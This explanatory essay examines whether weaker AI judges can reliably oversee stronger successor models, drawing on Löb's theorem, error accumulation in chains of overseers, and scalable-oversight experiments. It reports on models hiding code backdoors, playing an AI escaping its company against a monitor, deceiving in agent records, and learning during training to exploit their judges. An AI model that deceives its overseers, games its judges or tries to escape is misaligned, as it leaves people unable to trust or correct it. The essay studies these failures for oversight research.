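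In practice, E would almost certainly be inconsistent. If the model accepts the ordinary rules of arithmetic and also one wrong product of two twenty-digit numbers, E proves a contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that any given theory is sound, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent it from approving a stronger successor. But a proof in E then gives no reason to trust anything. People who rely on the model's judgement need some other reason, such as its record on questions whose answers they know.

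### What the judge's approval means

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models read a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, then label the answer correct or incorrect. The weaker model doesn't have to prove that its label is right, and it is sometimes wrong. A designer could require a formal proof with each label, but then a proof checker would certify the answers, and the model would only look for proofs.

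Each label also concerns a single answer, so it is a much smaller claim than soundness. A judge can label that answer correctly without assessing the successor's other conclusions.

Developers want more general assurances too, for example that fewer than 1% of a new model's answers to a certain kind of question are wrong. Random sampling can support a claim like this. If 1% or more were wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers would all be right would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 right answers out of 300 are good evidence, whatever axioms the model uses. The inference assumes that the judge recognises wrong answers, that later questions resemble the sample, and that the model doesn't behave differently when someone is testing it. All three assumptions get harder to defend as the model becomes more capable, for reasons mostly unrelated to Gödel's theorems.

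The claim that the successor is logically stronger is also doubtful. On ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles whose solutions are grids, Elasky and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. This large difference in skill is no evidence of a difference in axioms, since comparing a grid with the correct one is a finite check that any theory of arithmetic can reproduce. But this premise matters least, because if a judge did have to prove its successor sound, Löb's theorem would stop it from approving even a successor with the same axioms.

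The theorems therefore don't forbid a weaker language model from judging a stronger one. That doesn't mean it judges well.

### Whether the theorems matter anyway

Fallenstein and Soares studied the Löbian obstacle in agents that rely on formal proofs, though they considered it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on such proofs (abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). They used proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. Demski's later tiling theorems replace proof with expected utility but still address when an agent can trust its successor.

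*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, concedes that the draft's content is very far from how a realistic AI would work. It compares the draft to a description of a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. According to the post, such a description is a long way from a working chess computer like Deep Blue, but anyone who can't give one is confused about chess.

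The post argues for studying proofs mainly because small risks add up. Suppose a program changes its own code a million times, and each change has a separate one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63%. Testing each change on sample problems leaves a separate risk each time, but if the changes are justified by proofs from true axioms, all million conclusions are true. The post limits this argument to certain changes, such as those to code that represents the program's goals, and to early stages of development. The argument also requires each version to accept reasoning that its successor has not yet done, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

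Trusting successors without a proof can lead an agent to postpone a task forever. Suppose a controller has to open an outlet at some point, with no deadline, and slightly prefers to wait. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version has the same goal and will open the outlet, so waiting is safe. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the outlet never opens. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. It can affect any agent that trusts its successor merely because the two are alike, whether or not the agent uses formal logic.

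Others doubted that the formal work would be much use. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, reviewed a research programme that covered reasoning about successors, decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. He led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had made a grant to MIRI. He agreed that existing formal accounts of reasoning were unsatisfactory but thought early advanced AI systems probably wouldn't be understandable in the programme's terms. He had found no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design it or fix its problems.

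Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if those researchers did little other work on alignment. He lowered the estimate to about 10% after taking other approaches into account. He found training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of the most promising alternative. His estimates cover the whole programme, not just the Löbian obstacle. He still favored funding some of the work, partly because few others would.

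Soares replied that he didn't expect advanced AI code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He was concerned about small early decisions that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security holes. He thought a better basic theory would let designers rely less on guesswork in decisions like these.

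Dewey seems to have been right so far about language models, which learn to reason from human writing, not from axioms that someone chose. But the argument about accumulating risk is still good, because it applies to any long series of fallible approvals.

A reader of the 2013 post objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The reply was that an exact model at least lets us say what is missing. For example, adding axioms to a theory never removes a theorem, but new evidence can make a probable conclusion improbable. Methods that depend on proofs staying valid therefore don't carry over directly to agents that use probabilities.

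Another reader suggested keeping the program's procedures for thinking and deciding fixed, and letting only its store of beliefs grow. With a fixed judge, no judge has to certify another, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't come up. But the reader noticed that a goal in the fixed part has a meaning only in relation to beliefs, which can change. A more practical drawback is that a fixed AI judge doesn't become more capable as the models it judges improve.

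### Chains of overseers

Alternatively, each approved model could judge the next one. But if approval means a proof of soundness, the original judge could already approve every model in the chain without help from the others.

Let "T certifies U" mean that T proves Prov_U(φ) → φ for every arithmetical sentence φ. All the theories here include basic arithmetic. Suppose T certifies U and U certifies V. Then T certifies V:

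1. Take any φ. Since U certifies V, U proves the sentence Prov_V(φ) → φ. Call this sentence χ.
2. U's proof of χ is a finite text that T can check, so T proves Prov_U(χ).
3. Since T certifies U, T proves Prov_U(χ) → χ.
4. So T proves χ, which is Prov_V(φ) → φ.

Certification is therefore transitive, but it passes only from stronger theories to weaker ones. A consistent T that certifies U proves Con(U), which U cannot prove, so each theory in the chain lacks some theorems of the one before it. The chain also can't return to T, because if V certified T, then T would certify itself and, by Löb's theorem, be inconsistent.

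With fallible judges, a chain can reach a more capable model, but errors accumulate. If a chain has ten links, and each is 95% reliable given that the one before it held, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each link would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

This calculation doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent, since each 95% already accounts for the earlier links. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formula for chains in which each model's output is the next one's input. If each model fails with probability V, a chain of d models fails with probability 1 − (1 − V)^d. This formula does assume that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the result. But models from the same family often share biases, which makes their errors dependent, and a later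 model can sometimes repair an earlier one's mistake.

Suppose we know only that each judge is wrong 5% of the time overall. The table shows how shared errors affect a chain of ten such judges, compared with two who examine the same faulty model. In the "mostly shared" row, a flaw that makes every judge wrong has a 4% chance of occurring, and the rest of each judge's errors are separate.

| How the errors overlap | All ten links hold | Both judges miss the same fault |
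|---|---|---|
| Never at the same time | 50% | 0% |
| Independent | 60% | 0.25% |
| Mostly shared | 86% | 4% |
| Identical | 95% | 5% |

Shared errors make the chain more likely to hold, because the failures tend to coincide instead of being spread over many separate occasions. But they also make a second opinion much less useful. Adding a second judge cuts the chance of missing a fault from 5% to 0.25% if errors are independent, but only to 4% if they are mostly shared. If every judge in the chain has the same blind spot, a fault in it can pass from one model to the next undetected. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, warns that reviews that depend on one another can undermine oversight in this way.

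### When intermediate judges help

A judge is more reliable when the model it judges is only slightly stronger, whereas we have so far assumed a fixed reliability for each link. This is a reason to take many small steps, though each step adds another chance of failure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) worked out when the benefit outweighs the added risk in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

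They measured how well language models oversee one another in four games:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by talking and voting.
- **Debate:** a judge decides which of two debating models is defending the right answer.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a malfunction in a working program, and another inspects the code for it.
- **Wargames:** one model plays an AI that tries to escape from a company, and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

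Engels and colleagues used the results to give every model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They used the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below another has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not noticeably better opponents. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the opponents more than the overseers. Stronger opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

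A chain of overseers starts with a trusted model, which oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the next overseer. Let g be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let a be the rating advantage that an overseer has over an opponent of equal general ability. If general ability improves both roles at the same rate, point for point, their formula for the chance that all n steps succeed simplifies to

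p(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))^n.

More steps make each gap, g/n, smaller, but all of the steps have to succeed. For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | No advantage for the overseer | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% | 88.2% |

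Engels and colleagues prove that when neither role has an advantage, a single step with no intermediate judges is always best. When overseeing is the easier job, a few steps help, and they can help much more when the gap is larger. If the gap is 2,000 points and the overseer's advantage is 1,500, one step succeeds about 5% of the time and ten steps about 99%. Designers would therefore gain more from making the overseer's task easier than from adding layers of oversight.

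Engels and colleagues used the ratings from the experiments and the best number of steps for each game to estimate the chance of success across a gap of 400 points. It was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The chance generally fell as the gap grew. Debate's figure is close to the 50% that a judge would score by tossing a coin.

These estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming the steps were independent. The opponents deceived because their prompts told them to, and real systems might deceive more skilfully or not at all. The calculation also assumes that a model that has lost one game can be trusted to oversee the next, although stopping one escape attempt doesn't show how the model would act as a judge.

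The same study considers a case where oversight has to succeed repeatedly and one failure means a permanent loss of control. With a 5% chance of failure each round, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 14 rounds.

### Giving the judge a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested one way to make the judge's task easier. In the basic arrangement, the stronger model answers a problem and argues for its answer, and the weaker judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. In the second arrangement, a critic, also from the stronger model, reads the answer and agrees or disagrees with it. This is a form of debate in which neither side has to defend a position it would not have chosen.

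The tests used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, all with answers that a program can check. The last column of the table shows how much the judge's score changed when a critic took part. The score weights right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Solved alone (stronger model, judge) | Change, in points |
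|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In those two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could add little. The judges also checked far fewer claims after seeing a critic's response, and treated its disagreement as something to summarise. In the pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tested its claims, for example by trying an input that the critic said would make the program fail.

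Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis. They also leave open whether it holds for questions without checkable answers, where help in judging would be most valuable. The judge and the stronger model came from the same developer in every pair, so the results don't show whether a judge from another developer would catch different mistakes.

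A critic's claim is most useful when the judge can easily test it. For example, a judge that could never have found a bug itself can still run the program on one input the critic suggests. But unlike a proof checker, a model acting as judge may skip the test.

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on questions that few people can answer from memory. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic.

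In the main experiment, people chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterward. Hearing a single model argue for one side did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even after these gains, the judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so any chain of certification that depends on such a judge is unreliable at that step.

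Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading one debate helped people answer a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they count as a benefit that carries over, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

When the AI judges weren't assigned any beliefs beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. The models started out much more accurate than the people and so had less room to improve, which makes the comparison in the paper's title less clear-cut than it sounds.

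Larger panels of AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, as one would expect if the judges share many of their errors. Discussion could make the verdicts less accurate. On panels of identical models, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. On panels of different models, the pattern was reversed. This is some evidence that using different models as judges helps.

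None of these experiments involved a model trying to pass as safe over a long task. *FormalJudge* (2026) comes closer, because it used records of AI agents at work, some of which involved deception, such as convincing fake files. The agents and judges were Qwen-2.5 models in four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, giving 16 pairings. The judges examined 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent.

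Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents they judged grew larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. The FormalJudge system combines a language model with formal verification, and its lead over the best ordinary judge grew with the size of the agent. As with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal conditions are the right ones.

### Judges in training and review

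AI developers use AI judges both to assess finished models and to train new ones. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model rates the answers of the model being trained, and those ratings serve as rewards. Developers use these ratings, human labels or both for work that no program can check, such as creative writing or designing experiments.

When a judge's verdicts are used to train a successor, rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, but approving a wrong one teaches the successor that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs where a critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as they did without the critic.

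A model in training can also learn what its judge overlooks, so a judge that was 95% accurate before training may be much less accurate on the answers that training produces. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that training by debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with standard AI feedback.

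Developers can test for some of these problems in advance. Elasky and colleagues suggest that, before relying on a critic, developers check whether it spots wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. The survey of self-improving systems recommends independent review, records of where each piece of evidence came from, and comparisons between versions under matched conditions. It also recommends retesting the oversight whenever the process that produces new versions changes.

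An outside body could measure how independent two judges are by giving both of them 400 answers whose correctness is already known. If each judge is wrong about 20 of them and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong about only one or so. If they are both wrong about the same 16, the second judge adds very little, even if it comes from a different company.
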